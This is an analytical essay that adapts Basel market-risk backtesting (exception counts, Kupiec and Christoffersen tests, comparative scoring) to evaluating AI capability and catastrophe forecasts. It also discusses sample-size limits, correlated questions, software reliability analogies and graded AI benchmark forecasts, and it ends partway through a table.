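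Banks now calculate capital from Expected Shortfall (ES), as the Basel Committee proposed in 2013, but they still count exceptions to VaR. The Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* bases ES on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases and sets VaR at the 99% level. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. With heavy tails, ES can be much larger than VaR, and a bank can pass the count while badly underestimating its worst losses.

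### How often the count misleads

A correct model can have a bad year and a poor model a lucky one. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the probability of each count, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent. Grouped by zone, these are:

| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
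| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with a 2% exception rate, twice what is allowed, stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one error and increases the other. A regulator who tolerated six exceptions instead of four would wrongly suspect only 1.4% of correct models but would miss 76% of those with a 2% rate. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cutoff keeps both errors low.

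These models differ more than they appear to. If losses are normally distributed, a bank that covers 97% of days instead of 99% could be using a bound of 1.88 standard deviations when it needs 2.33, which is nearly 25% higher.

The current rules also set a limit for each trading desk, which loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level. This limit is so lenient that a desk with five times the allowed rate of exceptions still has a 52% chance of staying within it.

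Nolde and Ziegel point out that the regulator also favours the bank by starting from the assumption that the bank's bounds are high enough. A more cautious regulator could assume that the bounds are too low until the bank proves otherwise, but a year of data is hardly enough to prove it. A model with a true exception rate of exactly 1% has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, so even a year without exceptions wouldn't rule out a rate of 1% or more at the usual 5% significance level.

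### Testing the rate, the timing and the size

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, offered a formal test of the exception rate. With x exceptions in n days and an allowed rate of p, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(x / np) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n − np))].

LR measures how much better the observed rate explains the record than the allowed rate does. If the model is correct and the record is long, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so an examiner who rejects models above that value should rarely reject a correct one. Over 250 days at an allowed rate of 1%, five exceptions give an LR of 1.96 and seven give 5.50, so she would reject the model at seven or more.

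She would also reject it if there were zero exceptions, where LR is 5.03, because having none suggests that the bound is too high. The Basel count doesn't check for a bound that is too high. However, a correct model produces either zero exceptions or at least seven in 9.5% of years, rather than the intended 5%, because 250 days is too short for the approximation to be accurate.

Kupiec's approach can also use the time until the first exception. For a 99% bound, a first exception within six days is early enough to reject the model. This test rarely detects a faulty model, although it could spare AI forecasters a wait of years for a result. A model with double the allowed rate of exceptions has one in its first six days only 11% of the time, compared with 6% for a correct model.

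Neither method considers whether exceptions come in clusters. A bank with four exceptions in a year stays in the green zone even if they fall on consecutive days, when its model has evidently failed to adjust as the market became riskier. In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a stricter condition. As Nolde and Ziegel state it, the probability of an exception must be 1% every day, given everything known the day before.

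Christoffersen's test for clustering compares the rate of exceptions on days after an exception with the rate on all other days. In the example, three of the four days that followed an exception were exceptions too, compared with one of the other 245. A likelihood ratio like Kupiec's comes to 23.5, far above the cutoff of 3.84. The ratio would have been only 0.13 if no two of the four exceptions had fallen on consecutive days. An examiner can test the rate and the timing together by adding this ratio to Kupiec's and comparing the sum with a cutoff of 5.99.

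Tests of ES also account for the size of exceptions. In a test by McNeil and Frey that Nolde and Ziegel describe, the examiner looks only at days with an exception. She subtracts the ES forecast from each loss and divides the result by that day's forecast volatility, the typical size of a daily movement. The average should be near zero. Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of $12 million, an ES of $14 million and a volatility of $5 million every day, and its three exceptions are losses of $13 million, $15 million and $35 million. The adjusted errors are −0.2, 0.2 and 4.2, which average 1.4. The bank is well within the green zone, but one of its losses was two and a half times the average it forecast for such days. With only three exceptions, however, the result depends on the $35 million loss.

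A cruder check uses two bounds and no ES forecast. If a model is correct, 40% of the losses above its 97.5% bound should also be above its 99% bound. Suppose six losses pass the lower bound in a year, close to the expected 6.25, and all six also pass the higher one. If the model is correct and losses are independent, the chance that all six would pass the higher bound is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. This check would be easy to use for AI forecasts, since many forecasters already give several percentiles.

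### Comparing a forecaster with a standard

A forecast can pass all these tests without being the best one available. Nolde and Ziegel simulated 5,000 days of returns and tried nine forecasting procedures on them. Some assumed the wrong distribution for daily shocks but still had almost exactly 1% exceptions, so the exception rate could not distinguish them from procedures that assumed the right one.

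In a comparative backtest, the examiner scores the bank's forecasts and those of a standard procedure on the same days and takes the difference each day. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is

T = average difference / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted if they are correlated over time. With scores where lower is better, a strongly negative T favours the bank. At the 5% level, the bank is in the green zone if T is below −1.645, in the red zone if T is above 1.645, and in the yellow zone in between.

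Unlike Basel's zones, which reflect increasingly strong evidence against one model, these zones compare the bank's model with a standard. In this comparative version, which Fissler and colleagues proposed and Nolde and Ziegel developed, green means that the bank's model did better than the standard, red means that it did worse, and yellow means that the data are inconclusive. If the regulator requires green, the bank has to prove its model superior. Fissler and colleagues compare this to the approval of medicines, where a company has to run trials against an existing treatment or a placebo. In their simulation of 250 days, a better-informed model reached the green zone 87% to 88% of the time and never landed in the red zone.

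### Twenty questions about AI

In an invented example, Grace answers 20 questions about AI capability, one after another. For each, she gives an upper bound that she is 95% sure the result won't exceed. One question is about the longest task that any AI system will be able to complete half the time by the end of the quarter. If her bound is 40 hours and the result is 55, that is an exception. A calibrated forecaster expects one exception in 20 questions.

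The Basel Committee gives a rule for drawing the zones with other sample sizes. Yellow begins at the first count where a correct model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many exceptions or fewer, and red begins where that probability reaches 99.99%. For 20 questions and a 95% bound, green is 0 to 2 exceptions, yellow is 3 to 5, and red is 6 or more.

| True exception rate | Green (0–2) | Yellow (3–5) | Red (6 or more) | Chance of 4 or more |
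|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (calibrated) | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 67.7% | 31.2% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| 15% | 40.5% | 52.8% | 6.7% | 35.2% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 89.3% |

Kupiec's test rejects a forecaster with four or more exceptions. A calibrated forecaster has that many only 1.6% of the time, so four would be strong evidence against Grace. But if her true rate is 15%, three times what she claims, the test rejects her only about 35% of the time. Rejecting her at three exceptions would raise that to 60%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 7.5%. The test works well only for gross overconfidence, such as 95% bounds that fail 30% of the time.

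Zero exceptions would not prove the bounds are good either. A forecaster with a 10% exception rate would have none 12% of the time, compared with 36% for a calibrated forecaster.

The comparative test also works poorly with 20 questions. Suppose all results are scores out of 100, the standard procedure extends the recent trend and adds a generous margin, and Grace's bounds are 10 points lower. The pinball loss for a 95% bound is 0.05 for each point the bound is too high and 0.95 for each point it is too low. On 19 questions the result stays below both bounds, so Grace's loss is 0.5 lower than the standard procedure's on each. On the other question the result is 4 points above her bound and 6 below the standard one, so her loss is 3.8 and the standard procedure's is 0.3. Her average advantage over the 20 questions is 0.3 and T is −1.5, which leaves her in the yellow zone.

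Without that one exception, she would have gained about 0.5 on every question. The differences would hardly vary, so T would be strongly negative and put her deep in the green zone. T uses the observed variation to estimate uncertainty, and a record without exceptions omits the cases where low bounds score badly. A forecaster with recklessly low bounds and a short run of luck could therefore beat the standard convincingly. An examiner should treat a comparative result from so few questions as meaningless unless the record includes some exceptions.

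### Few periods and unlike questions

Banks get a new result every trading day, but many AI forecasts look a year or more ahead. Issuing them more often doesn't help much, because the periods they cover overlap. If Grace gives a one-year bound every January, April, July and October, all four bounds cover November, and one unexpected jump that month could cause four exceptions. Nolde and Ziegel note that the simple binomial count holds for forecasts one step ahead, and that longer forecasts need more complicated methods.

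Bankers dealt with this problem by testing a shorter horizon than the one they cared about. Capital rules are based on losses over ten days or more, but examiners count exceptions on single days because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for the comparison to mean much. AI forecasters could similarly give bounds for non-overlapping quarters. Five capability measures would then produce 20 results a year, but these would be worth fewer than 20 independent results because a single new model might exceed several bounds at once. Good quarterly bounds would also be weak evidence that a five-year forecast is accurate, since that depends much more on whether the trend continues.

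Exceptions can be counted across AI questions that differ from each other. A bank's portfolio also changes from day to day, and the examiner doesn't have to assume that losses on different days follow the same distribution. If every bound is correct given what was known when the forecaster set it, each has the same 5% chance of failing, whether it concerns hacking or biology. But the binomial probabilities apply only if the forecaster knows the earlier results before setting the next bound, which isn't the case for twenty bounds set on the same day for the same deadline.

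But mixing questions can hide a weakness. Suppose Grace's bounds never fail on 15 easy questions but fail 20% of the time on five about cyberattacks. Her overall rate is 5%, and her chance of four or more exceptions is only 0.7%, less than half that of a calibrated forecaster. The Basel Committee suggested backtesting parts of a bank's portfolio separately to find the source of a problem in the overall count. Separate counts can also reveal a weakness that the overall count misses. If the examiner counted exceptions on the five cyberattack questions separately and rejected any forecaster with two or more, she would reject Grace 26% of the time and a calibrated forecaster 2.3% of the time. However, someone would have to choose the groups before seeing the results.

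### Agreeing on the outcome

Banks test their risk forecasts against daily profit or loss, and AI risk has no equivalent outcome. But even bankers argued about how to measure theirs. Fees add steady income that can hide a bad risk model, while trades made during the day can cause losses that the model was never meant to cover. The current rules therefore require two calculations. One is the actual result without fees, and the other is the result the bank would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The examiner counts exceptions under each and uses the higher count.

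AI examiners could adopt the same solution by comparing each forecast with two results. One could come from a fixed test, with the same tasks, tools and computing budget each time, and the other could be the best result anyone achieved by any means. If a system exceeded the forecast bound only on the second result, the forecaster may have understood the models well but underestimated what users could do with better tools. Both results would measure capability, not harm. The benchmark also needs room for scores to rise, because if it is nearly solved, the bound may be 100%, which no score can exceed.

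The Basel Committee's rule on missing data is also worth borrowing. If a bank can't calculate its result or its VaR for some day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't avoid exceptions by losing data. A similar rule would suit a developer that forecasts its own models' abilities and then drops a risk category or doesn't run the test. It would be unfair to an outside forecaster, who has no control over what the developer publishes.

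### Bounds that never fail

The easiest way to avoid exceptions is to set absurdly high bounds. Basel regulators don't mind this much, because a bank that overstates its risk has to hold more capital. An AI forecaster faces no such penalty. Kupiec's test would detect overly high bounds given enough questions, but 20 are too few, since zero exceptions would give an LR of only 2.05.

A forecaster can even match the expected rate of exceptions without knowing anything, by setting 19 bounds impossibly high and one impossibly low. This gives her exactly one exception in 20 questions. An examiner could detect this by checking whether exceptions depend on the level of the bound, one of the conditional tests that Nolde and Ziegel describe.

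A more direct remedy is to publish the average pinball loss next to the number of exceptions. If the result is 70, a bound of 80 gives a loss of 0.5 and a bound of 100 gives a loss of 1.5, so the loss increases with needless caution. Developers would also face a cost like the banks' if they had to act on their own forecasts. For example, if a company had to add safeguards whenever its upper bound passed a danger threshold, setting the bound too high could lead to expensive precautions for a harmless model.

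### Consequences, and who would count

A failed backtest costs a bank money, and the penalty depends on the size of the apparent error. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to AI without a capital requirement. Suppose a developer's 95% upper bounds have failed on three of 20 questions, or 15%. If its errors are normally distributed, its bounds are about 1.04 standard deviations above its central forecasts, when they should be 1.64 above. Multiplying the distance between forecast and bound by 1.59 would correct this. If the developer predicted a score of 60 for its next model with an upper bound of 70, the regulator would treat the bound as 76, and safeguards tied to it would start earlier. The developer could object that a calibrated forecaster has three or more exceptions in 20 questions 7.5% of the time, but as in the yellow zone, it would have to show that its method was sound.

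No AI regulator has this power, but some companies will soon have outside examiners. In September, six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

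These commitments don't mention testing forecasts. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. But an auditor would be well placed to run an exception count. Before a company trained a new model, it could give the auditor upper bounds for the model's scores on a fixed set of dangerous tasks. The auditor could then count how many results exceeded them, including results for models the company never releases. The main weakness is that each company will hire its own auditor, who would be less independent than a bank's supervisor, which the bank doesn't choose.

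## How many outcomes does a backtest need?

Twenty questions were too few to test Grace's 95% bounds well, and forecasts of catastrophe concern events far rarer than one in twenty. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed experts, whose median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Suppose two forecasters gave these figures as rival estimates for the same years. The fivefold difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it could take centuries to learn from outcomes alone which estimate is better.

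### What a quiet record rules out

If an event has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so quiet a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

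After 30 quiet years the bound is 10%, which rules out neither forecast. The bound falls to 1.5% after 200 quiet years and to 0.3% after 1,000. For short records, the rule gives a bound that is slightly too high. After 10 quiet years it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a rate, and using that bound as the estimate can make a danger look smaller than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate was at most 0.023%. Using that figure as the rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the paper's best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a monitoring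 system that has never raised a false alarm, by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate and then taking the first real alarm too lightly.

### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

A quiet year has a probability of 0.997 under the lower forecast and 0.985 under the higher one. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Someone who began at 50–50 would give the lower forecast 53% after ten quiet years. For evidence of 20 to 1, the number of quiet years has to satisfy

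(0.997/0.985)^n = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) = 2.996/0.01211 ≈ 247.

A single epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of the higher forecast by 0.015/0.003 = 5, which cancels the evidence from 133 years without an epidemic. Two epidemics in a decade would favour the higher forecast by about 23 to 1. The lower forecast would need centuries without an epidemic to gain equally strong support.

Even 247 years is optimistic, because it assumes that no epidemic happens. If the true risk is 0.3%, there is a 52% chance of at least one epidemic in that time, and the average wait to reach odds of 20 to 1 is about 410 years. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, which nobody expects of a risk that depends on AI. The odds also compare only these two forecasts, so if the true risk were 0.01%, a record with no epidemics would still favour 0.3% over 1.5%, even though 0.3% would be 30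 times too high.

### Asking many questions at once

An examiner who can't wait could ask thousands of separate yes-or-no questions about a single year, such as whether each of several thousand companies will have a serious AI incident. Suppose the forecasters give 0.3% and 1.5% on every question, the true probability is 1.5%, and the questions are independent. On each question she subtracts the higher forecaster's Brier score from the lower forecaster's:

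No incident: 0.003² − 0.015² = −0.000216

Incident: 0.997² − 0.985² = 0.023784

The average difference is 0.985 × (−0.000216) + 0.015 × 0.023784 = 0.000144. This equals 0.012², the square of the error in the lower forecast, as the formula for the expected Brier score implies.

The two possible differences are 0.024 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.024 × √(0.015 × 0.985) = 0.00292, about 20 times the average. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average has to lie 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. The standard error is 0.00292/√n, so

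n = (2.487 × 0.00292 / 0.000144)² ≈ 2,500.

With the log score the same calculation gives about 1,600.

The numbers are large partly because the examiner has to show that the true rate is above 0.9%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, where their expected Brier scores are equal. If she only wanted to reject 0.3%, she could count incidents in about 370 questions and reject it if there were four or more. But that wouldn't show that 1.5% is the better forecast, since the true rate might be 0.8%.

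Luck also matters a lot when the probabilities are ordinary. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, pits a perfect forecaster against one whose probabilities are off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster wins 24% of 50-question tournaments.

Large tournaments are even less reliable at finding the best forecaster. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best contestants never won. Their forecasts were nearly the same, so their scores were too, while a few of the many mediocre contestants scored better because their errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. Aldous warns that the model treats contestants' errors as independent,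 whereas people who study the same evidence tend to err in the same direction.

### Questions that share a cause

Shared errors are a particular problem for AI forecasts. If a new training method makes models much more capable, their scores in hacking, biology and software engineering may all rise sharply in the same year. A forecaster who expected slow progress will then guess too low on every question, and so will everyone who relied on the same trend. Agreement among ten such forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

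The examiner can estimate how much this costs her. If each of n score differences has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Independent questions would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is 40/12.7, or about 3.1. Adding questions barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

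An effective sample of 2,500 therefore requires a correlation below 0.0004. For incidents with a 1.5% probability, a correlation of 0.0004 means that an incident at one company raises the probability at any other from 1.5% to 1.54%. If the correlation is higher, as it almost certainly is among companies that all use the same few AI models, no number of companies gives an effective sample of 2,500.

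How the forecasters disagree also affects the correlation. If one expects faster progress on all 40 questions, a single surprise can decide the whole comparison. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who deliberately created this kind of correlation by basing every political forecast on a guess about one election. If each forecaster instead expects faster progress on about half of the questions, the same surprise helps both about equally, and the comparison depends more on their judgement of individual questions.

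Organisers rarely know the correlations, so they have to approximate. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, which uses a 2024 tournament that compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters, proposes giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 64 counts as about six. A group of forty would count as 5.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17 in the formula above and is higher than the count for a correlation of 0.3. Metaculus accepts that people can reasonably disagree about these weights.

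The weights changed the results considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, and another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. For the bot that did best against the professionals, the 95% interval for its average advantage ran from −14 to 28 points, so it might have been worse than they were. At that stage, no bot's comparison had a total weight of more than 47 questions.

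### When one loss outweighs the rest

Estimating how large losses will be is even harder. Suppose that each year, AI-enabled attacks have a 99% chance of costing $1 billion and a 1% chance of costing $500 billion. The true average is about $6 billion a year. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no bad year, and its average would then be $1 billion, a sixth of the true average. If it contains exactly one, its average is about $26 billion, more than four times too high. These errors cancel out across all possible records, but most records understate the risk.

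The worst loss in that example has a known size, but a Pareto distribution, which modellers often use for heavy-tailed losses, has no maximum. Its exponent α is 1 divided by the extreme value index, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The "80/20" pattern, in which the largest 20% of losses make up 80% of the total, corresponds to an α of about 1.16. If yearly losses follow this pattern, roughly 60% of the long-run average comes from years with losses so large that they occur less than once in 50 years on average. A 50-year record has a 36% chance of containing no such year.

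*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates how many observations give an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a normal distribution. A Pareto distribution with an α of 3 requires 543, even though its variance is finite and many researchers would treat it as well behaved. The 80/20 pattern requires over a billion more observations than the normal distribution.

Scores for loss forecasts also have this problem. Finn, for example, beat Eva on the tail scores because of a single bad year. The examiner can limit the problem by asking only whether losses will pass $100 billion, but then she learns nothing about how far past that they might go.

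### What testing could not show about software

Engineers faced the same limits when computers began to control aircraft. A common target for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target isn't excessive, because a single system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

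They then worked out what a test without failures can show. Suppose an examiner has no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

She therefore gives it a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, she would have to watch it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure.

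An examiner who starts with some confidence in the system needs less testing, but most of her conclusion then comes from that initial confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The examiner reaches 50% after the test only because she started at 46%.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails on one in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

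Fixing faults as they appear makes a system safer but makes its safety harder to measure. Littlewood and Strigini report test data on a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long run without failures to be confident in the fix. AI developers also replace their models, often within months, and a clean record for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

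Some engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining several moderately reliable programs. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, two fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, engineers who assumed independence would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low, and a one-year test would have only about an 8% chance of revealing the error. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

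An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, such as a model's refusals and a separate filter on its answers, also assumes that they fail independently. But wording that gets past one may well get past the other. To deal with unprovable claims, British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to accept any risk estimate below a fixed floor, so a developer would need separate protections to claim a lower risk.

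### What extra data costs in assumptions

The table shows how several shortcuts would change the epidemic example. The tenfold increase and the starting odds are invented.

| Change to the test | Quiet years needed to reach 20 to 1 | What the examiner has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 247 | The risk stays constant |
| Count smaller epidemics, ten times as likely under both forecasts | 23 | Small and large epidemics keep the same ratio |
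| Pool ten kinds of disaster, each with the same two forecasts | 25 | The ten are independent, and the same forecaster is right about all of them |
| Ask about each month instead of each year | 249 | The monthly risk is a twelfth of the yearly one |
| Start with odds of 4 to 1 for the lower forecast | 133 | The evidence behind those odds is sound |

Lowering the severity threshold brings the largest gain here. But AI might mainly help attackers with the difficult steps that now keep most attacks small. Large attacks would then become more likely while small ones hardly changed, and a good record of forecasting small attacks would be falsely reassuring. Extreme value theory also assumes that the pattern in moderate losses continues in larger ones. Near misses are useful only if we know how often they turn into disasters.

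Pooling requires the examiner to decide which cases are alike. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. With no prior opinion about the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8% even if the new project is just like the old ones. They ask whether building an automatic landing system resembles building the software that flies the plane, and note that no convincing measure of similarity exists. Judging whether skill at forecasting cyberattacks carries over to epidemics is no easier.

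Shorter horizons don't help with a rare event of constant risk, because the amount of evidence depends on the total time observed and the number of events, regardless of how many questions that time is divided into. The Brier test would need about 31,000 monthly questions instead of 2,500 yearly ones, which is still over 2,500 years of observation. Short horizons do help with quantities that change every few months, such as benchmark scores, provided that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. Metaculus says its method doesn't address whether the best forecasters on one-year questions can be trusted on 100-year ones.

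Prior information can have the biggest effect. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Adding the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, and a belief that the new one is very unlikely to be more than five times as dangerous, lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

The choice of prior still matters when an examiner claims to have no prior opinion. With ten cases and no events, the priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance give 95% bounds ranging from almost zero to 24%. Doctors could reasonably start from what they knew about the old contrast agent, but AI catastrophe has no such predecessor. An examiner who borrows a rate from natural epidemics or past terrorism has already assumed much of what the two forecasters disagree about.

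## How accurate have forecasts of general AI capability been?

A forecast of next year's benchmark score takes only a year to check, so people have already graded several sets of forecasts about general AI capabilities. In most of them, AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected. The forecasters may be biased, or one or two surprises may have made many related forecasts wrong at once.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

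In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt as saying that true performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

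In a second contest, for 2023, the best MATH score (69.6%) fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score (86.4%) fell at the 66th. Outcomes should fall at every percentile of a calibrated forecast equally often, so neither result suggests miscalibration. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated than in the first contest, but the superforecasters again guessed too low.

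The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute, 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages between June and October. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

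By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. The log scores are calculated from those probabilities. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Log score, superforecasters | Log score, experts |
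|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The institute's headline figures are the average probabilities that superforecasters and experts gave to the actual outcomes, 9.7% and 24.6% respectively. An average probability isn't a proper score, because a forecaster would maximise it by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. But the experts also did clearly better on the log score. Their lead of about 1.04 means that they typically gave the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Low probabilities are partly to be expected on the three benchmarks, where even a good forecaster has to spread probability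 over many possible scores, but that doesn't explain the low probabilities on the olympiad question.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the experts' lead disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, but predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH. A grader can therefore use the same tournament to argue that people expect too much change or too little, depending on which questions she picks.

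The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. It didn't beat the trend. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but the evidence is weak.

### Benchmarks in 2025

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey in the winter of 2024–25 made much more accurate forecasts of general benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and FrontierMath consists of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, and the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

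| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on all four questions, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and no change would have missed by 9. The intervals also look about right, since 80% of them should contain the result. (The OSWorld figure may predate Epoch AI's correction of the score.) Between 127 and 149 people gave valid intervals on each question, but there were only four results to test them against. A different FrontierMath score could have made most of the intervals on that question wrong.

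The nearly perfect FrontierMath median is partly luck. Before the o3 announcement, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After the announcement, the best score was 24%, and the median forecast was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups gave a median of 40%. A fair record would date every forecast and grade the groups separately, because only the later respondents knew about the o3 result.

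AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general. Even this group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

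### Extending a curve

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two methods predict the score directly, using an S-shaped curve because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The other four first extend a straight line to predict the model's general ability, then use an S-curve to convert that into a score. They measure ability by either Elo rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers on Chatbot Arena, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks.

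Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
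| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

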